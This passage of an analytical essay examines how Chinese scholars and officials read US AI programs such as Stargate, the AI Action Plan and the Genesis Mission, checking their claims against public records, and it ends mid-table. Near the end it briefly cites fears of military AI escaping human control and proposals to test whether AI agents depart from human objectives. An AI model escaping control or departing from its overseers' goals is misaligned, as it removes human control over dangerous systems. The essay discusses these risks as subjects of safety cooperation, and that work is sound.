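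Zhu also doubted that Stargate would succeed. Elon Musk, then leading Trump's cost-cutting effort, had publicly questioned whether the money existed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable AI model that startled Silicon Valley. Zhu noted that discussion of Stargate suddenly declined afterward, and took DeepSeek as proof that no single country or company could decide how AI develops.

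### A national program for AGI

The most alarming Chinese account of Stargate in 2025 came from two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institutes of Science and Development, which advise on science policy. Li and Yang (2025), in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (roughly, "The challenges and lessons of America's 'Stargate Project' for China's AI development"), argue that the project deeply integrates government, companies and research institutions to speed up AGI development and so consolidate American technological dominance. China's science ministry commissioned the larger study of national science planning to which the paper belongs, so officials may have read it, but it does not necessarily reflect the ministry's opinion.

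The Chinese phrase for the project's goal is 技术霸主地位. 霸主 means an overlord or dominant power and shares a character with 霸权, hegemony. It can be less political than 霸权, because Chinese business writers also use it for a company that dominates its market. The journal's English abstract uses the milder "its position as a technology leader", so readers of the English would see an ordinary wish to stay ahead and miss the suggestion of domination in the Chinese.

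Li and Yang name Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank as Stargate's funders in their introduction, but they then describe the project as a long-term strategic plan and part of America's national AI strategy, which gives AI the same priority as defense. They say that it shows the value of 集中力量办大事, "concentrating forces to accomplish big things". Chinese leaders normally use this slogan to praise their own political system, so the researchers were fitting Stargate into a familiar Chinese model of how a country develops technology.

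Some Chinese commentators attribute many policies to Stargate, including multi-year government contracts, tax breaks, a body to audit the spending, and an ethics framework for AI. They also say that it explicitly aims to compete with and confront China, and that it seeks to limit Chinese influence in AI. OpenAI's announcement does not mention China, although Trump called China a competitor at the launch.

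### How much the state was involved

The evidence for all this is thin. None of the paper's 12 references is about Stargate. One is a Chinese commentary on American chip export controls, and most of the others cover subjects such as cloud computing, automated investment advice and data security in companies. Several of the policies are also hard to reconcile with what the public knew about the project by April 2025.

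| What Li and Yang attribute to Stargate | What was public by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Multi-year government contracts | Private partners announced their own investment |
| The same priority as defense projects | Trump promised help with energy supply |
| A body to allocate and audit the money | SoftBank was responsible for finances |
| Strict review of foreign investors and limits on their board seats | Japanese and Abu Dhabi investors held shares, and SoftBank's head was chairman |
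| An AI ethics framework and close regulation | Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order the day before the launch |

Some of the details probably come from a different proposal. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI and data center companies and a top defense priority rating for the things they needed. It also recommended keeping China-based investors off the boards of companies in strategic technologies. These ideas closely match three rows of the table. The commission only advises Congress, which had not created the program. If Li and Yang did confuse this proposal with Stargate, they attributed an advisory body's recommendations to a private company.

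In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) likewise called Stargate a new American company. He also promoted it at the White House and offered to use emergency powers to help it, so it is fair to say the project had political support. Integration is a stronger claim, since it implies that officials share in the decisions or the costs.

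The U.S. government's role in such projects has grown since then. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease a huge data center campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the U.S. Department of Energy, among others. Part of the campus is on land that the department controls at a former uranium enrichment plant, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026). The department had listed the plant among 16 federal sites where it could invite technology companies to build, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

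Private companies still carry the main financial risk. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SB Energy will own the campus and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The chipmaker Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and nobody else wants the site, up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell it. In a state program, one would expect the government to give that guarantee. Li and Yang's description fits Ohio in 2026 better than it fitted Stargate in 2025, but it still poorly describes who pays.

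### The dangers Li and Yang see

Li and Yang put export controls first among the dangers to China. They describe an American rule of 13 January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, a middle group could buy limited numbers, and China and others in the bottom tier could buy almost none. Their claim that Western countries use such measures to curb the rapid development of Chinese AI meets the test for the containment reading.

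Li and Yang also say that Stargate has further strengthened these controls, but they don't explain how. The Biden administration issued the rule eight days before Stargate's launch, so Stargate cannot have caused it. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the rule while continuing to support Stargate. The two policies could still be parts of one strategy, but Li and Yang offer no evidence of a link, such as an official citing the data centers to justify a new control.

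Li and Yang's other worries are mostly commercial. Amazon and Microsoft already dominate cloud computing, and more compute could help American companies take customers from Chinese ones abroad and eventually in China. The United States could write technical standards that Chinese products fail to meet, and its pressure on Japan and the Netherlands could leave China with fewer research partners. Li and Yang also fear that Washington could use AI in cyberattacks to steal data about Chinese models. The abstract also lists fierce competition for skilled people, but the chapter on dangers does not develop this point.

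Most of these dangers would exist without Stargate. Amazon and Microsoft led the cloud market long before 2025, and the United States had been pressing its allies about chip equipment for years. The amount of compute is new, but Li and Yang say little about what would happen if OpenAI used it to build AGI. They define AGI as AI that can learn, understand and create in ways that approach human intelligence, but the harms they list are lost market share, weaker influence over standards and stolen data.

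For this reason the paper only partly fits the breakout reading. It goes further than the commerce ministry or any of the scholars of the CHIPS Act by describing American dominance as the goal and advanced AI as the means. But it never suggests that the dominance would be permanent. Li and Yang want China to move from following other countries to running alongside them and then leading, which would be pointless advice if they thought Stargate could end the race.

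### What they want China to do

Li and Yang see Stargate as both a model and a threat. They recommend that Beijing set clearer long-term goals for AI, much as they think Washington has done with AGI, and bring government, companies and universities together to pursue them. They also want Beijing to spend a larger share of the state budget on basic AI research and create special funds to attract private money.

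They also want Beijing to continue "East Data, West Compute", a national program that sends computing work from China's crowded east to data centers in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. Their example of cooperation between companies and universities is Huawei, which worked with universities and suppliers on 5G mobile networks. They propose offering research money to Chinese specialists who return from abroad, and offering leading foreign researchers good salaries, housing and schooling for their children.

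Li and Yang advise China to take an "application-oriented" path suited to its own conditions, which means subsidizing manufacturers, hospitals, banks and farms that adopt AI. They also recommend joining international open-source projects, in which developers share their models and code, to get around American restrictions. They do not propose a single giant project like Stargate or a sum to match its $500 billion.

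This is odd advice from people who believe a rival is mobilizing the whole country to build AGI. If they expected AGI to decide which country dominates, they would presumably put China's money into reaching it first, or urge Beijing to stop the Americans. More likely, they regard AGI as a slogan for very good AI and expect the country that uses AI best in its industries to benefit most. They may also have had a practical reason to exaggerate the American state's role, since advisers who want more public money for research have a stronger case if the American government is already spending on it.

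### The Manhattan Project comparison

A month later, Li Zheng (2025) reached almost the opposite view in *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解* (roughly, "Only cooperation can solve Stargate's predicament"). Li is deputy director of the American studies institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the think tank of the Ministry of State Security. The Global Times published his article in mid-May, after reports that Stargate was struggling to raise money.

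Li Zheng disagrees with people who call Stargate the Manhattan Project of the AI age because of its size. He thinks that Stargate, unlike the wartime project, has to earn continuing revenue from the market. He also thinks the investment is so large that American customers alone will not be enough, so its backers need to sell abroad as well.

If investors put $500 billion into Stargate and wanted a return of 10% a year, it would need annual profits of roughly $50 billion, before the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete chips. According to press reports, OpenAI's entire revenue in 2024 was under $4 billion. The company was growing very fast, but nobody could be sure it would grow fast enough.

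Li Zheng bases his argument about tariffs on the need for foreign sales. He estimates that American tariffs, especially those on steel and aluminum, raised the cost of building data centers by 5% to 15%, though he gives no source. Washington exempted some semiconductors, but not all the networking and cooling equipment. Trump had postponed his "reciprocal" tariffs without canceling them, which left investors unsure about interest rates and currencies. Foreign governments might also retaliate against American technology companies and digital services, and Li Zheng expects AI to be among the first targets.

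The effect on costs is probably smaller than it sounds. Suppose a campus costs $30 billion, with $20 billion spent on AI chips exempt from tariffs and $10 billion on everything else. If tariffs raise the cost of everything else by 5% to 15%, the total rises by $500 million to $1.5 billion, or at most 5%. Companies prepared to spend $30 billion would dislike the increase but would probably build anyway. Losing foreign customers could do much more damage, though Li Zheng was predicting this retaliation and could not yet cite an example.

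He also argues that the comparison fails on technical grounds. Nuclear and space programs had clear goals and a fairly clear technical route, so the country that spent the most could turn an early lead into a growing one. AI's technical route has changed several times in a few years, so a government or company that spends heavily on one approach may still fall behind a competitor with a better one.

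This part of the argument has less historical support. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of making bomb material at once because its scientists did not know which would work. Data centers are also less tied to one approach than Li Zheng suggests. The same chips can train many kinds of model, and companies can put newer chips into an old building. In a statement that Deutscher quotes, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly described the Ohio campus as facilities that OpenAI could upgrade with each new generation.

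The commercial objection is stronger, but it doesn't settle what Stargate is for. A company can sell chatbots to pay for a data center and also use the data center to pursue AGI, as OpenAI says it intends to do. Because it needs revenue, Stargate depends on lenders and customers who can withdraw, which makes it less secure than a government program with a wartime budget.

Li Zheng also sees Stargate as an example of "sovereign AI", the idea that each country can build a complete AI industry and use it to compete. He believes the project's difficulties show the opposite. By May OpenAI was already planning to extend Stargate to other countries in the name of "democratic AI", a phrase he finds ideological. But Stargate never really fitted the idea of sovereign AI, because it had Japanese and Emirati shareholders from the beginning and relied on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

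The article is closest to the industrial-policy reading. Li Zheng describes the United States as trying to build an industry at home while damaging it with its own trade policy, and he says nothing about holding China back. He was writing for a mass-market newspaper during a tariff dispute, and his conclusion that the United States needs cooperation is also Beijing's official line. CICIR's analysts may privately give the security ministry a more worrying assessment. Still, he chose to present the American project to readers as troubled rather than dangerous.

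### DeepSeek and the value of scale

Both Zhu and Li Zheng use DeepSeek to show that money does not guarantee leadership. Li Zheng goes further, arguing that DeepSeek gave the industry a more sustainable way to get high performance at low cost, so people could no longer assume that a larger investment would produce better technology. Li and Yang do not mention DeepSeek, which may be one reason they find Stargate more threatening.

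DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million. This figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so it is not the full cost of catching up with OpenAI. Still, DeepSeek came close to its American competitors with fewer advanced chips, which few people in Washington had expected.

A more efficient method also helps the company with the most chips. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and both adopt a method that does ten times as much with each chip. The Chinese company can now train a model that only the American company could have trained before, but the American company can train a far larger one, and its advantage in compute is still ten to one. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies were free to copy them.

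The importance of the remaining advantage depends on how much models improve with more compute. If the gains become small, a follower with one-tenth of the chips can stay close, and Stargate looks wasteful. If the largest models can do things that smaller ones can't, such as speeding up AI research itself, the leader might pull further ahead. Li Zheng thinks this sort of effect, in which the strong get stronger, applies more to nuclear weapons and space than to AI. He bases this on the record up to May 2025, when DeepSeek was the most striking recent case. One follower's success is decent evidence that a lead can be short, but it doesn't rule out a longer lead later.

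DeepSeek gave Chinese writers a reason to doubt that a breakout was possible, whatever Americans intended. Someone with that doubt could believe the worst about American motives and still see no need for drastic action against a data center.

### The delays of July 2025

The Global Times returned to Stargate in late July with *“星际之门”还未开启,美国又放“大招”?* (roughly, "Stargate has yet to open, and America makes another big move?"; Ni, 2025). The article previewed Trump's AI Action Plan, a set of federal policies, and relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank and OpenAI had disagreed over where to build and had completed nothing in six months. The companies had cut their near-term goal to one small data center by the end of the year. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, had told investors in June that Stargate was "not formed yet".

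Ni also reported OpenAI's response, which was that it would develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data centers with Oracle and expected to exceed its original commitment. OpenAI did not say where or when. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the rest of the article, Ni relayed American worries about electricity supply and about losing to China. He mentioned the aim of turning the United States into a "computing empire", but in a passage about a project in difficulty.

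As in January, nearly all the doubts came from American newspapers. Citing them lets a Chinese newspaper make an American project look weak without arguing the point itself. It also makes the article better evidence of what Chinese readers were told than of what Chinese analysts had concluded.

The Journal's report concerned the partnership between SoftBank and OpenAI. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was well advanced, though readers could easily conclude from Ni's version that nobody had built anything. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the site using satellite images and company records, shows that the first building was nearly finished by 28 June 2025. Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips that month, and the building was fully running by late September.

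### Where Stargate stands

In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites, bringing the plan to about 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026 work had begun at seven American sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put their planned capacity at more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, comparable to New York City's peak electricity demand. That would be enough to run the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, about as much AI compute as existed in the world at the end of 2025.

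Abilene is the only site in operation. Oracle announced on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November. By then the campus had the computing power of about a million H100s and had cost about $31 billion. Nearly halfway through the four-year plan, this is about 6% of the promised $500 billion, although the partners have also spent money on the unfinished sites.

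Progress elsewhere is uneven. Texas has approved a large gas power plant for the campus in Shackelford County, where construction is well underway, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). The main builder has started work in Michigan, according to *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026). In New Mexico, Oracle has sent the developer a formal notice to protect itself if the project is late for reasons beyond its control, according to *Válságban az Oracle gigantikus adatközpont-építési projektje* (HWSW, 2026), a Hungarian account of a Bloomberg story. The Wisconsin site may miss its planned 2027 start because it lacks approval for its grid connection, the Russian site ServerNews reported in *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

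| Site | Planned capacity, including cooling | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | All eight buildings probably running (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction, with a permit for its power plant (November 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, likely to be late (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First building had a steel frame and part of its roof (March 2026) |
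| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Under construction, waiting for grid approval (October 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Main builder at work (June 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (February 2026) |

The Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy is separate from the seven sites. At about 8 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, it would be nearly as large as all seven together. Deutscher reports that the first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and that construction will continue until 2032.

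Zhu and Li Zheng were right in 2025 that raising the money for Stargate would be difficult. HWSW reports that in September 2026 banks were offering $18 billion in loans for the New Mexico site at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a sign that investors saw a real risk of losses. But lenders and suppliers have kept the project going on a scale that neither writer seemed to expect, and it has not shrunk as Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin did. Even so, after construction began at Abilene, OpenAI gave up an expansion that would have brought the site to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

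## Chinese readings of the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Chinese writers who described Stargate as a state program went beyond the evidence, since private companies own it, but the American government itself created two later programs. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists federal policies for speeding up AI development, and the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched that November, has the national laboratories work on AI for science. Chinese scholars wrote a good deal about these programs, though officials said little. Two of the scholars concluded that Washington wanted to make its lead over China in AI impossible to close.

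### What the two programs ask for

The infrastructure chapter of *America's AI Action Plan* says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that America's "path to AI dominance" depends on changing this. The plan proposes faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants, a larger grid, training for the workers who would build this infrastructure, and high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that federal agencies with a lot of land would also look for sites for data centers and their power plants.

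Trump's AI Action Plan kept Biden's subsidies for chip factories but proposed different terms. According to the law firm Davis Polk, its recommendations include removing "extraneous policy requirements" from CHIPS Act projects and getting a strong return for taxpayers. The government took its stake in Intel a month later. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction, which describes it as a set of policy recommendations for achieving "the President's vision of global AI dominance".

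Trump's executive order of 24 November, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave more specific instructions. It directs the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, to connect their supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for science and to build AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks on their own. In a hypothetical battery project, a model might suggest a new material, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the results would go back into the model.

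The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 90 days to identify the computing resources available for the work. The secretary was to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. The Department of Energy said the overall goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

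The order sets no budget, and many of its instructions apply only if Congress provides the money. It does not mention China or AGI. But Trump opens it by saying that America is in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, and he calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

### The official response

An AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the Action Plan the day after its release. The reporter described the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance and stay ahead of China, and mentioned Trump's complaint that American technology companies had built factories in China. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun addressed neither point and did not name the United States, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025). He said that all parties should promote open and inclusive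 AI, and that the emphasis should be on sharing its benefits rather than on "confrontation and competition".

The mild tone suited the timing, because Premier Li Qiang was about to open the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China published a 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on 26 July. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization, as Guo noted in the ministry's briefing of 29 July. Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, told Global Times reporters Chen and Zhang (2025) that the United States led in advanced models while China had plenty of uses for them, so the best technical solutions would need both. Three days after Trump promised to win the AI race, Beijing could present itself as the country offering cooperation, which was probably more useful to it than arguing with him.

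The foreign ministry does not appear to have commented on the Genesis Mission, and it had been just as quiet about Stargate. Its briefing on 26 November, two days after the Genesis order, opened with a question about Japan and Taiwan. The ministry also had the autumn's trade truce to protect. The commerce ministry still responded sharply when American officials threatened in July 2026 to sanction Chinese AI companies for allegedly copying American models, accusing Washington of stigmatizing Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds".

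### How the Manhattan Project comparison reached China

The Global Times' website covered the Action Plan mainly through its American critics. Li Ziyu (2025), in *特朗普政府“AI行动计划”被抨击* (roughly, "Trump administration's 'AI Action Plan' comes under attack"), reported that they called it a disguised gift to large technology companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said technology billionaires had written the plan and that it would serve them. Li also complained that the American news site Axios had "dragged in China again" by presenting the plan as a way of staying ahead of China.

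The complaint was unfair to Axios, since Trump's advisers had brought up China's grid themselves. But it suggests that the newspaper was not trying to warn readers of an American bid for permanent supremacy, because an editor with that aim would have welcomed the framing that Li resented.

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project in a headline on 20 November, before the order was issued. The Hong Kong financial site Finet attributed the comparison to the Department of Energy's chief of staff, who had said that the administration considered the AI race as important as the Manhattan Project or the space race. Finet's writer accepted that Trump's team was ambitious but doubted that it could deliver, given Stargate's troubles, and expected the pressure to bring Chinese chipmakers more support from Beijing. *美洲标准化焦点* (2025) (roughly, "American Standardization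 Focus"), a quarterly by standards researchers in Shanghai, describes Genesis in its contents list as a plan for a large AI-driven research platform, without making the comparison.

Researchers at Fudan University took the comparison of Genesis to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project most seriously. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao et al., 2026) argued that the mission's "policy intensity and organizational scale" made it a nationwide mobilization comparable to those two projects, rather than an ordinary adjustment to science planning.

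Trump had compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the Fudan researchers described this as a comparison of scale. The comparison is weak in terms of money, people and buildings. The Manhattan Project built secret factories and whole towns to produce one weapon, while the Genesis order begins with inventories of computers and data that the government already has. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025), a report for the American Institute of Physics, also described officials as comparing the programs in scale.

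Li Zheng, the state think tank analyst, had rejected the Manhattan Project comparison for Stargate because Stargate had to earn money. That objection does not apply to Genesis, which has no customers. Its laboratories have also designed nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and the first challenges that the department made public include weapons work, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. For a Chinese analyst who suspects a military purpose, those challenges are better evidence than Trump's opening paragraph.

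"Mobilization" also sounds less critical in Chinese politics than it may in English. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Party's Politburo that China should use the advantages of its "new whole-nation system" to develop AI. Chinese researchers who say that Washington is mobilizing the nation may be alarmed, but they may also mean that it has adopted a sensible method.

### Xiao Qian on industrial policy

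*Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025) gives the clearest industrial-policy reading of the Action Plan. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote it in English for China-US Focus, a website with many foreign readers. She writes that the administration wants to keep America's technological leadership by cutting regulation, building data centers at "wartime speed", expanding nuclear power and bringing chip factories home. She treats infrastructure as central because, without energy and data centers, American ambitions in AI would remain largely aspirations.

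Xiao's evidence is mostly about building. She cites executive orders, Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on imported chips, and investment promises from companies such as Meta and Texas Instruments. Promises are weaker evidence than construction, and she wrongly describes Stargate, a private company, as the administration's own program. Still, one would expect chip tariffs and factory pledges from a government that wanted more manufacturing at home.

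The American plan is titled *Winning the Race*, but Xiao never mentions China as the competitor. Her article shows that a Chinese specialist could explain nearly all of the plan's infrastructure measures without assuming a hostile purpose. She may still think the policy harms China, since an article for foreign readers may leave out things that a scholar would tell colleagues.

### Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue on locking in the gap

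A month later, two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai gave Chinese readers a much darker account. Lu Chuanying is a professor of international relations who works on cybersecurity, and Cai Yue is a doctoral student. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (roughly, "The new stage of the China–US AI contest in the Trump 2.0 period"), Lu and Cai (2025) argue that national security is now the core consideration in American AI policy.

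They see three pressures on Trump. First, AI is expensive and may not repay the investment, so the government relaxes its rules to keep companies going. Second, the "tech right", a group of conservative entrepreneurs and investors around Sacks, has unusual influence in the White House. Third, other countries are catching up, above all China, whose developers have built capable open models with limited compute.

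They call energy policy a "core pillar" of Trump's AI policy. They cite an American laboratory's forecast that data centers could use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, and they conclude that Trump has expanded a technology competition to include power plants and the grid. In their view, Washington also hopes to tighten its control over core technologies by securing a supply of compute that can keep growing. They mention Stargate only in a table of policies, and they place chip subsidies under "economic nationalism", the wish to anchor valuable manufacturing in America.

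In Lu and Cai's account, infrastructure supports the American strategy, but the main weapons against China are export controls, visa limits, pressure on allies and military spending. They argue that as Chinese models approached the performance of American ones, Washington's goal changed from 继续领先, "continuing to lead", to 锁死差距, "locking in the gap". In their view, the United States now wants to make its lead structural, so that China cannot catch up.

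No ministry or scholar writing about the CHIPS Act had gone that far. A gulf that China can never cross would be a permanent lead, which the breakout reading requires, but Lu and Cai say little about using advanced AI to get it. Their argument is best described as containment aimed at a permanent lead. In their account, the United States stays ahead by keeping chips, data and people away from China, rather than by building an AI so powerful that nobody could catch up. Li and Yang's article on Stargate included AGI as the means but not a permanent lead.

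Their evidence that Trump changed American aims is uneven, because several of the measures they cite began before he returned to office in January 2025. They attribute a February 2024 rule on buying American goods to the Trump administration, although Biden was president. They also count a data rule of 8 January 2025, twelve days before Trump's inauguration, and a Pentagon command plan that they date to 2025 but cite from a March 2022 announcement. They say that CHIPS Act grants are "no longer" unconditional, but the law included the guardrails from the beginning.

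The chip controls of 2025 are better evidence. In April Washington in effect stopped sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and of a similar chip from AMD. This clearly fits an attempt to hold China back. But in July the administration allowed the sales again in return for about 15% of the revenue. A government determined to make the gap permanent would not be expected to let its rival buy AI chips in exchange for a share of the revenue. Lu and Cai answer that the sales take customers from Huawei and let Washington track the chips. That may be right, but if both banning and allowing sales count as locking in the gap, it is hard to think of an American chip policy that would not count.

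Later in the article, Lu and Cai give a good reason to be careful about such conclusions. They warn that secrecy around military AI makes it hard for each country to judge the other's abilities, so planners assume the worst and mistake defensive measures for offensive ones. The same caution should apply to data centers and research programs.

### Why they still see room for cooperation

Lu and Cai propose working with Washington, despite their description of its goal, because they think some accidents would hurt both countries whoever was ahead. They mention military AI that escapes control, a flood of convincing fake videos, and AI attacks on power grids and other essential systems. A mistake in one of these areas could set off a chain of events that neither government could stop.

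Lu and Cai want the two governments to agree on red lines for autonomous weapons and AI attacks, develop compatible ways of testing models, and set up an emergency line like the Cold War hotline. As precedents, they cite Xi and Biden's agreement in 2023 that the risks of advanced AI needed attention, the first official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and the two presidents' further discussion of the subject in Lima that November. Lu and Cai admit that agreement between governments is extremely difficult under Trump, so they put more hope in universities and companies. They note that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft's research arm kept working together during his first term.

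These proposals don't require trust in American motives, since two armies that expect to fight can still want a hotline. But they do suggest that Lu and Cai see limited danger of the gap being locked in, because people who expected it to become permanent soon would probably propose something more drastic than a hotline. Lu and Cai recommend open-source models, Chinese chips and partnerships with developing countries, and they think American attempts to block China's progress are shortsighted because that progress has continued.

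### Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo on technology and power

Cai Cuihong of Fudan, who had earlier written with Wang Biye about technology policy as war, examined Trump's AI policy with the master's student Wang Yibo in *从技术到权力* (roughly, "From technology to power", 2026). They argue that Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all treated AI as a tool, trying to develop it and, to different degrees, to regulate it. In their view, Trump has since 2025 treated AI as a part of national power in its own right, much like an army or the size of the economy.

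Some Chinese analysts say Trump also treats AI policy as a display of his own power, by canceling Biden's policies and choosing officials for loyalty. They say AI has become a goal of American policy at home and abroad, tied to the country's survival and hegemony.

In this theory, infrastructure matters more than it does for Lu and Cai Yue. Compute, chips and energy are the "material basis" of American AI power, alongside a social basis of education and training and an international one of exports, alliances and technical standards. Cai and Wang Yibo describe Stargate as a company project that Trump valued highly. They also mention his July 2025 order to speed up permits for data centers and an April 2026 memorandum in which he used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to support power supplies and energy projects. They think the United States wants exclusive control over who in the world gets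 the most advanced chips. They place Genesis under energy because the Department of Energy runs it.

The article has more than 50 notes, many of them to American orders and official statements. But Cai and Wang Yibo cite no document when they infer Trump's aim. They rely on three slogans, "America First", "America is Back" and "Make America Great Again", and conclude that Trump equates building AI with expanding national power. None of the slogans is about AI, and Trump used "Make America Great Again" in 2016, years before the change they want to explain.

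The orders and figures in the rest of the article show that the government was doing a great deal, but they do not always show that its purpose had changed. The article lists the CHIPS Act's funding under Biden's technology policy but counts Trump's increase in the chip tax credit, a similar subsidy for the same industry, as building power. This distinction comes from the article's theory, since either measure would bring factories to America.

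Their handling of Genesis has a related weakness. They report that people regard it as a "national mobilization" on the model of Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and they take this as a sign of Trump's plan to expand American power. Their note cites the Fudan article by Xin and colleagues, including Wang Yibo. That article repeated a comparison American officials had used to promote the program, but in an academic journal it looked like an independent Chinese assessment. The White House's own release had called Genesis a "historic mobilization of resources".

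They also write that the government and companies share the investment, risks and returns in projects such as Stargate. This overstates the government's financial role in Stargate.

Their best evidence is Trump's quarrel with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In March 2026 the company objected to the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. If the administration only wanted American AI companies to succeed, it would hardly have punished one of the best. The episode supports the claim that Trump wants control as well as technical progress. It is less useful as evidence about China, because the dispute was over who decides how the American government uses AI.

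Cai and Wang Yibo conclude that the United States is trying to do more than contain China. They list American limits on Chinese investment, chips and academic exchange, but they think the largest change is that Washington now wants other countries to adopt a complete American package of chips, models and software. A country that has built its data centers around American equipment would find it hard to switch, and would lose its say over standards. Ni had reported a similar aim in July 2025, when American officials wanted to keep other countries from depending on Chinese AI. Dependence on American equipment would give Washington a strong but not unassailable position, as would the control over standards that Zhu had expected it to seek through Stargate. Cai and Wang Yibo mention AGI only as a risk that people are discussing, so their article does not support the breakout reading.

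### Cai's interview of August 2026

Three months after finishing the article, Cai Cuihong gave a more relaxed account to the Chinese news site Guancha. The English version, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), divides American policy into three periods. Trump restricted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, in his first term. Biden restricted the inputs to advanced AI, including chips, memory and the machines for making them. Trump has since moved toward "contesting dominance over the global AI ecosystem", and she cites the Action Plan's policy of exporting the full range of American AI products and standards.

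Infrastructure now appears mainly as an American weakness. Cai puts electricity and the grid first among the constraints on the United States, because companies replace models and chips quickly while a power plant or transmission line can take years to build. The country also depends on TSMC for its most advanced chips and partly on China for rare earths, and nobody knows whether the enormous investment will pay off. Residents have also protested against data centers, though Cai says most worry about water, electricity bills and who profits, and do not oppose AI itself.

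She also describes a wider range of views in American politics than the article did. Defense officials worry about the worst case. Commerce officials also worry that too many restrictions would make American firms lose foreign markets and speed up China's search for substitutes, and diplomats ask whether allies will follow. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic wants strict controls. All of them agree that China is the main rival but disagree on what losses are acceptable in competing with it. These disagreements are hard to reconcile with a policy that follows one man's pursuit of power, and they make a consistent long-term plan to lock China out less likely.

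She took confidence from the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew great attention in the United States. She says it shows that chip controls have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, though she accepts its developers' admission that the best American models are still better. Further American pressure would raise China's costs at first and might help its industry only much later. She cites a Stanford estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times larger in the United States than in China, but warns that it leaves out Chinese government money.

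Cai comes closest to discussing a breakout when the interviewer asks about Gary Marcus, an American critic of the AI industry who had argued that neither country could keep a permanent and overwhelming lead. She takes from this that AI competition is not a single contest "settled once and for all", because knowledge of how to build good models spreads too quickly. She adds that chips, compute and military uses of AI remain scarce and strategically important. A person who holds this view can still believe that Washington would like a permanent lead, but has less reason to fear it.

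Like Lu and Cai Yue, she thinks limited cooperation on safety is possible. Her first priority is to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. She also suggests common tests of whether AI agents depart from human objectives and a system for reporting serious accidents. None of these measures would require either country to share its best models.

### Slogans and spending

These authors rely on different mixtures of what American officials said and what they did.

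| Text | American words | American measures | Aim inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
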